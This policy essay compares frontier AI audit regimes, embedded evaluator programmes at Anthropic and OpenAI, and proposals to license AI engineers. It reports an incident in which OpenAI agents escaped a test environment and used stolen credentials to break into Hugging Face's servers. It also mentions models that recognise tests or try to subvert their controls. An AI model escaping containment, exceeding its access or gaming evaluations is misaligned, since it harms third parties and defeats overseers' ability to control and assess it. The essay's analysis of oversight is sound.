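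Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, left out the licence. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer if the amount didn't depend on the result, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that evaluators could certify their own competence and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

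The three approaches compare like this:

| | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Bill in committee | Leaked draft |
| Who may audit | A firm with relevant experience | A firm with a federal licence | A firm that registers and certifies itself |
| Main question | Has the developer kept its own rules? | Are its safeguards adequate? | Do its models and practices pose a catastrophic risk? |
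| If the auditor finds imminent danger | No duty to report | Tells Commerce, which can suspend the model | Tells Commerce, which must persuade a federal court |

Bullock's worry also applies to the FRONTIER Act to some extent, since a developer could shop around among licensed firms. Under the Act, however, a lenient verifier would have something to lose. How much it would lose depends on whether the Under Secretary finds out, and a lenient verdict on a rare danger could go unnoticed for years.

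Anthropic defended the draft as only a partial translation of its policy ideas. In AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026), a spokesperson stressed that it would make developers test their most powerful models and submit them to independent evaluation. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, described it as text shared with a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that companies circulate a draft bill to show what they are asking for. Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state laws. Hashim, who is otherwise very critical, says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment.

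### When the client pays

Under the Illinois act and the FRONTIER Act, the developer hires its own auditor, and under Anthropic's draft, the developer could also pay the evaluator. The best evidence on how this affects audits comes from factories in India.

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has made many polluting factories hire private auditors, who measure emissions and report them to the state's pollution board. The economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested the system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the board and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. For two years, one group went on hiring and paying auditors as before. For the other group they changed four things:

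- The experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants, without warning the auditor, and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit on particulates, the dust and soot from a chimney, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspiciously large number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. Although the legal limits had not changed, the plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

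The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers made them as a package. Applying its results from pollution audits to AI models is also a stretch. Still, Illinois should worry about how badly the ordinary audit system worked. Even if this year's fee is fixed, auditors who hope for next year's contract have a reason to be lenient, and the act does nothing about that. The temptation is probably stronger in AI, because an auditor who upset a developer would lose one of only a handful of possible clients, while a Gujarat auditor who lost one plant could find another.

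Some of the Gujarat reforms would be easy to copy. The Illinois act already charges large developers a share of the state's cost of administering the law, and legislators could add audit fees to that charge and use them to pay the auditors. Repeat checks would work for anything a second team can measure, such as whether a monitor catches planted attacks. Random assignment would be harder, because it needs enough competent auditors that it matters little which one a company gets.

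American accounting went through a similar crisis, and Congress chose a different remedy. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts that its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had let pass. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Accounting firms were then supposed to police each other through peer review, and Deloitte gave Andersen a clean report within weeks of the collapse. The firms had much less reason to be strict with each other than INPO's members, who could have their own plants closed by an accident at someone else's.

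In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Firms that audit listed companies must register with the board, which writes auditing standards, inspects samples of the firms' work and can punish them. Congress also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and gave independent directors the job of hiring auditors.

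The audited company still pays its auditor, so the American reform left the conflict of interest in place and gave a board the job of watching for its effects. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. The share across all audits is presumably lower, because inspectors deliberately pick risky ones. But the board could at least count the failures. The FRONTIER Act's licensing office would be AI's closest equivalent to that board, and the Illinois act creates nothing like it.

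### Evaluators inside the companies

While legislators debate, developers have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access, including company equipment, desks and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions.

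Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who report their conclusions. The company asks for evaluators who know how tests can go wrong and who hold no equity in it.

METR used this access for its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, from which the company redacted most of the key evidence. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly how much they are missing. An Illinois developer would also have to describe the nature of its redactions and justify them, but the auditor would have no right of its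 own to comment on them.

Anthropic also uses SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude, so it earns money when Anthropic's products succeed. Its evaluation won't necessarily be poor, but the arrangement resembles the mixture of auditing and consulting that Congress banned after Enron, and an evaluator without such ties would be more convincing.

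OpenAI's version is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for signs that models try to subvert their own controls, or those of their successors, during training, testing and internal use, and will check whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit to judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

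The assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot doesn't meet the pledge, but praises OpenAI for its choice of partners and for acting voluntarily.

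Embedded evaluators study the questions that matter most, such as whether a model would deceive its developer, but the weakness of the arrangement is that they have no legal right to be at the company. A developer that disliked what an evaluator wrote could let the agreement lapse, and an evaluator that wants to stay knows this. Illinois auditors will have that legal right, but they will mainly check whether the developer followed its own rules. The White House Accord commits its signatories to hiring outside auditors by the end of December but doesn't settle which of these two jobs the auditors will do.

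### Certificates and the British plan

Individuals can already get a credential for this work. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate (AIGP), which requires a multiple-choice exam on AI law, risk and governance. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, launched the Advanced in AI Audit certificate (AAIA) in 2025 for people who already hold an established auditing qualification. Neither certificate requires candidates to evaluate a frontier model.

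ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, also sets requirements for the firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that Anthropic holds a certificate for. The requirements cover matters such as the competence of the audit team, and a national accreditor can use them to decide whether a firm is fit to issue certificates. This completes the chain of accreditation and certification, but the certificate covers a company's paperwork and procedures, not the safety of a model.

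Britain has tried to plan the profession itself. The government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts from a market that already exists. Official research had counted 524 companies selling AI assurance in the country, of which only 84 specialised in it, and their customers had no good way to tell which were competent. The roadmap considered three remedies:

- certify or register the people who do the work;
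- certify the processes they use;
- accredit the firms that employ them.

It chose to certify people first. Certifying a process or accrediting a firm requires a written standard for what a sound AI audit looks like, and those standards are immature. A scheme for people can begin with skills and ethics and become more demanding as the methods improve. The argument is sensible, but it only shifts the problem to examiners, who also have to know what a competent auditor would do.

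The model is the UK Cyber Security Council, which the government helped set up in 2021. Cybersecurity then had many competing certificates, much as AI governance does now. The Council set a common standard and awards professional titles, including a chartered one, to people assessed by approved professional bodies. As with Chartered Engineers, the law protects the title, but anyone may do the work.

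A consortium chaired by BCS, Britain's chartered institute for computing, has the job of preparing for an AI auditing profession. The roadmap called for a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and guidance on the information auditors need from the companies they assess. The skills framework will be difficult to write, because the 15 people whom Groves and colleagues interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology disagreed about the right mix of skills.

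Few people may seek an AI assurance title, just as few British software engineers sought chartered status. Britain has no audit duty like the one that will create demand in Illinois, and Illinois doesn't recognise any title. If the Illinois attorney general announced that a British registration counted as evidence of "demonstrated competence", that might help the British scheme more than anything in the roadmap.

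### How deep an audit should go

People use "audit" for anything from an afternoon with a questionnaire to months inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a scale to distinguish them. It defines a frontier audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The scale's AI Assurance Levels run from AAL-1, where auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, to AAL-4, where they verify continuously with methods meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive them.

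The lowest and highest levels of the scale differ mostly in how much the auditor has to trust the developer. At the lowest level, the auditor has to believe much of what the developer provides, such as test results, while at the highest the auditor would need a way to confirm that the records are complete and that the model being tested is the one in use. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for the industry and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It finds that even the best current assessments lack features that are standard in other industries.

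The levels would make an Illinois report easier to read, since "substantially complied" means much more after a deep audit than a shallow one. They can't improve the underlying tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors intend. An auditor with complete access to a developer's test results will be misled if the model recognised the tests.

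Deeper audits also raise the question of whether private firms should do them. Merlin Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in other industries, including nuclear power and the life sciences, to see how governments and private auditors divide the work. They concluded that the right division depends on how great the risks are, how sensitive the information is and how costly it is to verify a company's claims. All three are high for advanced AI. They therefore recommend that public bodies take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors under public supervision could audit governance and security, and run tests that only require asking a model questions.

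By that division, a private firm can suitably do the Illinois audit, but a government should at least share much of the work that Apollo and METR are doing inside the developers. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union might need hundreds of staff. The FRONTIER Act would hand most of the testing to licensed firms, but the Under Secretary would still have to judge whether each applicant's benchmarks and methods were adequate, and would have 180 days to write the rules for making that judgement. Developers and evaluators are already trying to hire most of the people who could make it.

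## What licensing AI engineers would and would not solve

Auditors can only check an AI developer's work after it is done. Chinmayi Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, would rather control who may do that work.

### Three versions of the idea

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Sharma proposes requiring AI engineers to study at accredited universities and then get a licence before building commercial AI. Their profession would write and keep revising technical and ethical standards. Tribunals could fine engineers who broke the standards, or suspend or revoke their licences. Courts would apply the malpractice standard, which judges professionals by the customs of their field, and people could sue engineers without having been their clients.

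Sharma wants Congress to set up a single federal board, with lay members as well as engineers, to license AI engineers. The board would first define AI engineering. The definition would have to include training a model, but the board would decide whether it also includes collecting the training data or testing the model. Research labs and open-source volunteers would not need a licence, just as a doctor who studies a new treatment in a laboratory isn't practising medicine.

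Sharma relies most on the precedent of American medicine. In the mid-1800s perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and educated surgeons who dropped instruments kept using them without sterilising them again. After a wave of malpractice suits, doctors pressed for licence laws, longer courses and hard entrance examinations. Medical schools also began to teach bacteriology in those years, so some of the improvement in medicine presumably came from better science and would have happened without licences.

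NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, three computer scientists at University College Dublin, propose a narrower plan in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (2023). They would regulate only the person who signs off an AI system, whom they call an AI Architect. This person would approve each stage of development and deployment and vouch for the explanations people receive of the system's decisions. They want an individual to be liable because the law lets companies shield their owners from personal liability. They found that 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions must carry insurance against claims by people they harm. All 69 involve health, safety or people's rights, which they argue AI also threatens. But the 69 include auctioneers and letting agents, so the list is a loose guide to which work is dangerous.

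Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, arrived at licensing by a more sceptical route. By then at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many of the principles resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt, who works at the Oxford Internet Institute, argued that principles work in medicine because of four things AI development lacked:

- a common aim, the patient's health, backed by a legal duty to the patient;
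- a long professional history, with norms that doctors have revised after scandals;
- tested methods for turning principles into daily practice;
- ways to punish bad practitioners and compensate their victims.

An AI developer has no equivalent of a patient whose interests come first. Mittelstadt also cited a meta-analysis showing that a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless an organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it. His remedies included licensing the developers of high-risk systems first, such as facial recognition for the police, and focusing less on individuals and more on the companies that employ them.

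Since 2019, California and other states have passed laws that make the largest developers more accountable, but no state has passed such a law for individual engineers.

### Incompetent work

In 2020, developers rushed out hundreds of AI tools to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course, and built, tested and deployed some within four weeks. Sharma cites a review of 62 of these models that found none fit for clinical use. Basic errors in training and testing were common, and hospitals were already using some of the tools.

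A licensing examination could help by checking whether candidates can spot basic mistakes, such as testing a model on the same patients it was trained on. There is little evidence that licensing made other kinds of engineering safer, but it seems more likely to help in fields where many people sell a product without knowing the basics. Sharma thinks AI is one of them, and cites an estimate that only a third of developers know how to test a system properly.

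People who reach the largest AI developers have usually mastered the basics, because training programmes for AI safety researchers turn away more than nine applicants in ten. The mistakes that matter there are instead errors of judgement, such as trusting the result of a test that the model had recognised as a test. It would be hard to assess this judgement in a licensing exam, because experts disagree about the right answers.

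Many of the teams behind the Covid tools were also researchers, so Sharma's plan would not have applied to them until they offered their work to hospitals. At that point, a medical regulator could have rejected the tool, whoever had built it.

### Pressure from employers

Supporters expect a licence to help most when an engineer's employer wants to cut corners. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean careless treatment, because the doctor could lose the right to practise. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an earlier and shorter version of the plan, the licence gives an engineer the "trump card on development decisions". NiFhaolain and colleagues would make it unlawful to dismiss an AI Architect for carrying out professional duties. They compare the AI Architect to a solicitor who works for a single company. In England, such a solicitor's duty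 to the public comes before the employer's wishes.

A dispute at OpenAI shows what this might mean in practice. In July 2026 a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

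ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that the company gave his way of communicating with METR as the reason for firing him, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

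The researchers also feared that OpenAI might go back on a recent safety commitment, which the company denied (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

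Whistleblower law offers some protection, but perhaps not to someone who reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. California's SB 53 covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects their reports of a violation of the act, or of a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, but only if they report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report internally. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act covers workers who tell a public body or a supervisor about lawbreaking or a danger to the public. It doesn't mention private evaluators either.

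If the three had held Sharma's licence, OpenAI could still have fired them. The licence would have helped only if the profession's rules had allowed or required them to tell an evaluator what they told METR, and if the law had protected them for following those rules. Engineering codes don't clearly allow or require such disclosure. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers forbids members to reveal an employer's information without consent unless the law or the code itself authorises it, so a licensing board might have ruled against the researchers.

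But a board would have given the researchers a hearing. Its members, who would not have worked for OpenAI, could have read the messages and decided whether they were improper. That would have greatly helped whichever side was right. Legislators could get part of this benefit more easily by adding recognised evaluators to the list of people staff may report to.

### Methods that nobody has proved

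The ACM, the computer scientists' society, opposed licensing software engineers largely because software had no equivalent of the building codes behind an engineer's seal. The same objection applies to AI safety. Sharma replies that no profession has complete standards, and doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. The first rules can be crude bans on the worst practices, which the profession can refine.

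The comparison with drugs holds only in part. Doctors may not know why a drug works, but they can give it to a thousand patients and count how many recover. Developers can count common faults, such as misdiagnosis, in a similar way. They can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened, or for bad behaviour that a model may hide during tests.

Crude rules could still do some good. A board could forbid engineers from testing a model on its training data, or from running a dangerous model without its safeguards where it can reach the internet. The second rule might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

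Sharma's malpractice standard could work against such rules, though, because it defers to professional custom. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to see what it can do, so an engineer who did this in a poorly contained environment might have a defence that an ordinary jury would reject.

### Decisions that no single engineer makes

California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI entities and leaves room for up to a hundred defendants whom the state has yet to identify. It describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI:

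- tested models it knew to be dangerous;
- deliberately left out or removed their safeguards;
- used a flawed testing environment;
- ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before, that agents had got out;
- learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it, days later.

If all this is true, several teams probably contributed. One team might have removed the safeguards, another built the environment and a third watched the logs, while managers set the schedule. Mittelstadt expected that blame would be hard to assign, because often nobody fully understands an AI system and people can rarely trace a fault to one team member or one action.

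Sharma has two replies. The first, drawn from the Hyatt Regency case, is that whoever gives final approval should answer for everything, "from data curation to red-teaming". The second addresses the objection that boards and executives make the real decisions. Sharma argues that executives lack the technical knowledge to judge whether a plan is feasible or wise, so they depend on engineers, who could refuse if they had a licence to protect.

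The Hyatt rule doesn't fit this incident well because it applies to a final approval, and the agents were running inside the company on experimental models that nobody had approved for release. Sharma's exemption for research labs might have covered the whole episode. The Dublin plan fits better because an AI Architect would have to approve each stage of development. But the Architect, like Jack Gillum at the Hyatt, could not personally check all that work.

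Holding one engineer liable could also benefit the company by drawing attention away from it. Mittelstadt warned that codes for individuals steer debate towards unethical people and away from unethical organisations. NiFhaolain and colleagues insist that the Architect's liability would add to the company's rather than replace it.

In the Law Gazette in 2023, the British barrister Jacob Turner and policy specialist Tristan Goodman suggested regulating both AI firms and individuals, as British regulators do in finance. Those regulators decide which individuals to cover by the work they do, whatever their job title. Turner and Goodman would likewise regulate anyone paid to develop AI. This would avoid arguments over who counts as an engineer, but it would also cover many people who build harmless things.

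### Work abroad and open models

Engineers have to build a bridge where people will cross it, so a state can regulate every bridge on its land by licensing the designers. But a company can train an AI model in one country and sell it in another, so some of the work would probably move abroad if American licences became expensive or slow to get. Anyone can also download an open model and modify it at home.

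Sharma's federal licence would at least stop developers from choosing whichever state had the loosest rules. NiFhaolain and colleagues would start by requiring any company that wanted to sell AI to the government to get an Architect's signature, wherever its engineers worked. They compare the cost to that of pharmaceutical regulation. The purchasing requirement seems the most promising reply, because it depends on access to customers and not on where the work happens. The Texas licence for software engineers failed largely because no customer asked for a licensed engineer.

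Purchasing rules don't affect people who download a model instead of buying one. Sharma suggests that the profession could decide that releasing highly capable open models is against the public interest, and that Meta then couldn't make its engineers release them. This would bind licensed engineers in the United States, but not foreign companies or the open-source volunteers whom Sharma exempts.

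### When AI does much of the engineering

AI systems already write most of the code at the leading developers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that its agents' unaided success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

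The rule of responsible charge makes clear who is liable. Missouri's judges held that an engineer may delegate calculations but remains responsible for them, and the same would apply whether a junior colleague or an AI agent did them. Sharma adds that malpractice courts are used to assigning blame in large teams that include people without licences.

The rule also requires the engineer to have directed the work, which becomes hard to certify honestly when AI agents do it. Suppose an engineer's agents finish 40 tasks in a day, each of which would have taken a person three hours, and checking a task takes a tenth as long as doing it. Checking them all would take twelve hours, so the engineer will check a sample or ask another AI system to check the rest, and will sign for work that no person has read.

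Even careful checking may miss more than it seems to. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models what happens when AI drafts a *hazard analysis*, a list of the ways a system could hurt somebody, and a safety engineer reviews it. Siddique argues that the draft narrows the engineer's thinking in four ways. The engineer looks for the kinds of hazard already on the list, spends most of the time checking the list instead of searching for what is missing, and doubts any finding that the AI did not make. Managers also allow less time for the review because the draft took only minutes.

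In Siddique's example, there are 100 hazards to find. The AI finds 65 by itself, and an engineer working alone would find 85. If the engineer reviews the AI's draft, each effect reduces the engineer's ability to find the remaining 35:

**ability left = 0.8 (narrower search) × 0.3 (time spent searching) × 0.7 (findings kept) × 0.6 (time allowed) ≈ 0.10**

An engineer at full strength would find 85% of the missing 35, or about 30. At a tenth of full strength the engineer finds 3, and the total is 68. Siddique compares this with other ways of dividing the work:

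| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer, no AI | 85% |
| AI drafts, engineer reviews | 68% |
| AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| Engineer goes first, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

Siddique chose these inputs as plausible values, and nobody has measured them in real safety work. Some look too harsh. An engineer who spends 30% of the time searching would probably find more than 30% of what a full search would, because the easiest hazards turn up first. The advantage of working separately comes partly from having three engineers, since the same formula gives 84% with one engineer. Siddique also says that AI review would stop doing harm once the AI could find 74% of hazards alone, but the paper's formula gives about 84%.

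The finding that the order of work matters is more believable than any of the figures. It is consistent with a field experiment that Siddique cites, in which 758 consultants performed 19 percentage points worse with AI's help on a task beyond its abilities. The models in that experiment are long out of date, but better AI creates a different problem for licensing. If the AI found 95 of the 100 hazards, an engineer reviewing its draft under Siddique's assumptions would add less than one. The public would then be relying on the engineer's signature for work done almost entirely by an unlicensed AI.

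A licensing board could respond by requiring engineers to file their own analysis before they open the AI's. An inspector could check the order from the dates on the files. Employers would dislike the delay, and the rule would become pointless if engineers' own analyses became much worse than the AI's.

### Licensing something else

Governments could license companies or models instead of people, as aviation regulators approve aircraft. They could certify only the auditors, which is roughly the British plan. Or they could make a named company officer sign a statement, as the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company certify its accounts. Anyone who wilfully certifies a false report can face up to 20 years in prison.

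| Problem | License engineers | License companies or models | Certify auditors only | Officer signs a statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetent work | Prevents basic errors | Stops bad products if the regulator tests them | Finds some errors afterwards | Little direct effect |
| Pressure from employers | Helps if the law protects refusals | Regulator can say no when staff can't | Weak while the developer picks the auditor | Gives one senior person a reason to resist |
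| No proven method | Unsolved | Unsolved, but the regulator can withhold approval | Unsolved | Unsolved, but the officer can attest to facts |
| Company decisions | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Strong if the officer can stop the work |
| Work abroad, open models | Weak | Reaches foreign sellers, not downloads | Same | Same |
| AI does the work | Weak once checking falls behind | Applies whoever did the work | Applies, though auditors use AI too | Applies, but the officer may know little |

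Licensing companies or models works best for the last three problems, and licensing engineers works best for the first two. Sharma objects to company licences because only big firms could afford them. Engineers would then have to work for those firms, whereas engineers with their own licences could leave and start a rival. Sharma also finds it suspicious that leading AI companies have asked for company licensing. Legislators could answer much of Sharma's objection by requiring the licence only above a high threshold of revenue and computing power, as California does with its transparency rules.

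A statement from a company officer would take little effort and could come first. The officer could certify that the company ran every test in its framework, that its monitors were working throughout, and that the statement includes every objection raised by safety employees. Each of these claims has a definite answer today, without any advance in the science. The third would also have given OpenAI's researchers a way to put a disagreement on the record. But if officers faced no penalty for false statements made out of ignorance, staff would learn to withhold information from them.

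### Closed shops and lost talent

Critics argue that professions use licensing to keep competitors out, and Sharma concedes part of this. Cosmetologists in the United States need on average ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians, and nearly a third of the workforce is in a licensed occupation. Practitioners usually control the licensing boards. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, which had ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. Under the ruling, antitrust law can apply to a board run by practitioners if the state doesn't actively supervise it.

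Boards can also be too lenient with members of their own profession. Sharma writes that state medical boards are short of staff and money, and that the public sees their disciplinary process as slow and secretive. To address these problems, Sharma proposes a well-funded federal board with equal numbers of practising and non-practising engineers, and a separate agency, such as the Federal Trade Commission, to enforce the standards.

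These would help, but most of the people who know how to build frontier models, unlike most dentists, work for a handful of companies. Those companies' current and former employees would therefore write the examination, and even without bad intent they might test for the way their own employers work. A board could also punish critics, as Oregon's engineering board did when it fined Mats Järlström for his analysis of traffic lights. Outsiders without licences find many of the flaws in AI models, and a badly drafted law could discourage them from publishing.

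Turner and Goodman answer the economic objection by arguing that regulation gives a profession status and gives customers a reason to trust it. They point to British lawyers and accountants, who sell their services around the world. But those professions had generations to grow, and AI safety is short of people now. If AI engineers had to follow the usual American route of a four-year degree and four years of supervised work, a student who started in autumn 2026 would qualify in 2034. The field already has too few senior researchers to supervise its juniors. Many newcomers arrive from other subjects after a fellowship of a few months, and a strict licence would shut them out. If the board decided that testing a model counts as AI engineering, the licensing rule would apply to safety evaluators too.

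The Dublin plan avoids most of this burden because only the person who signs would need a licence. A company might need a few dozen Architects, and everyone else could join and leave as they do now. But the plan would leave unlicensed most of the engineers whose mistakes, or whose objections to their managers, were the reason for licensing.
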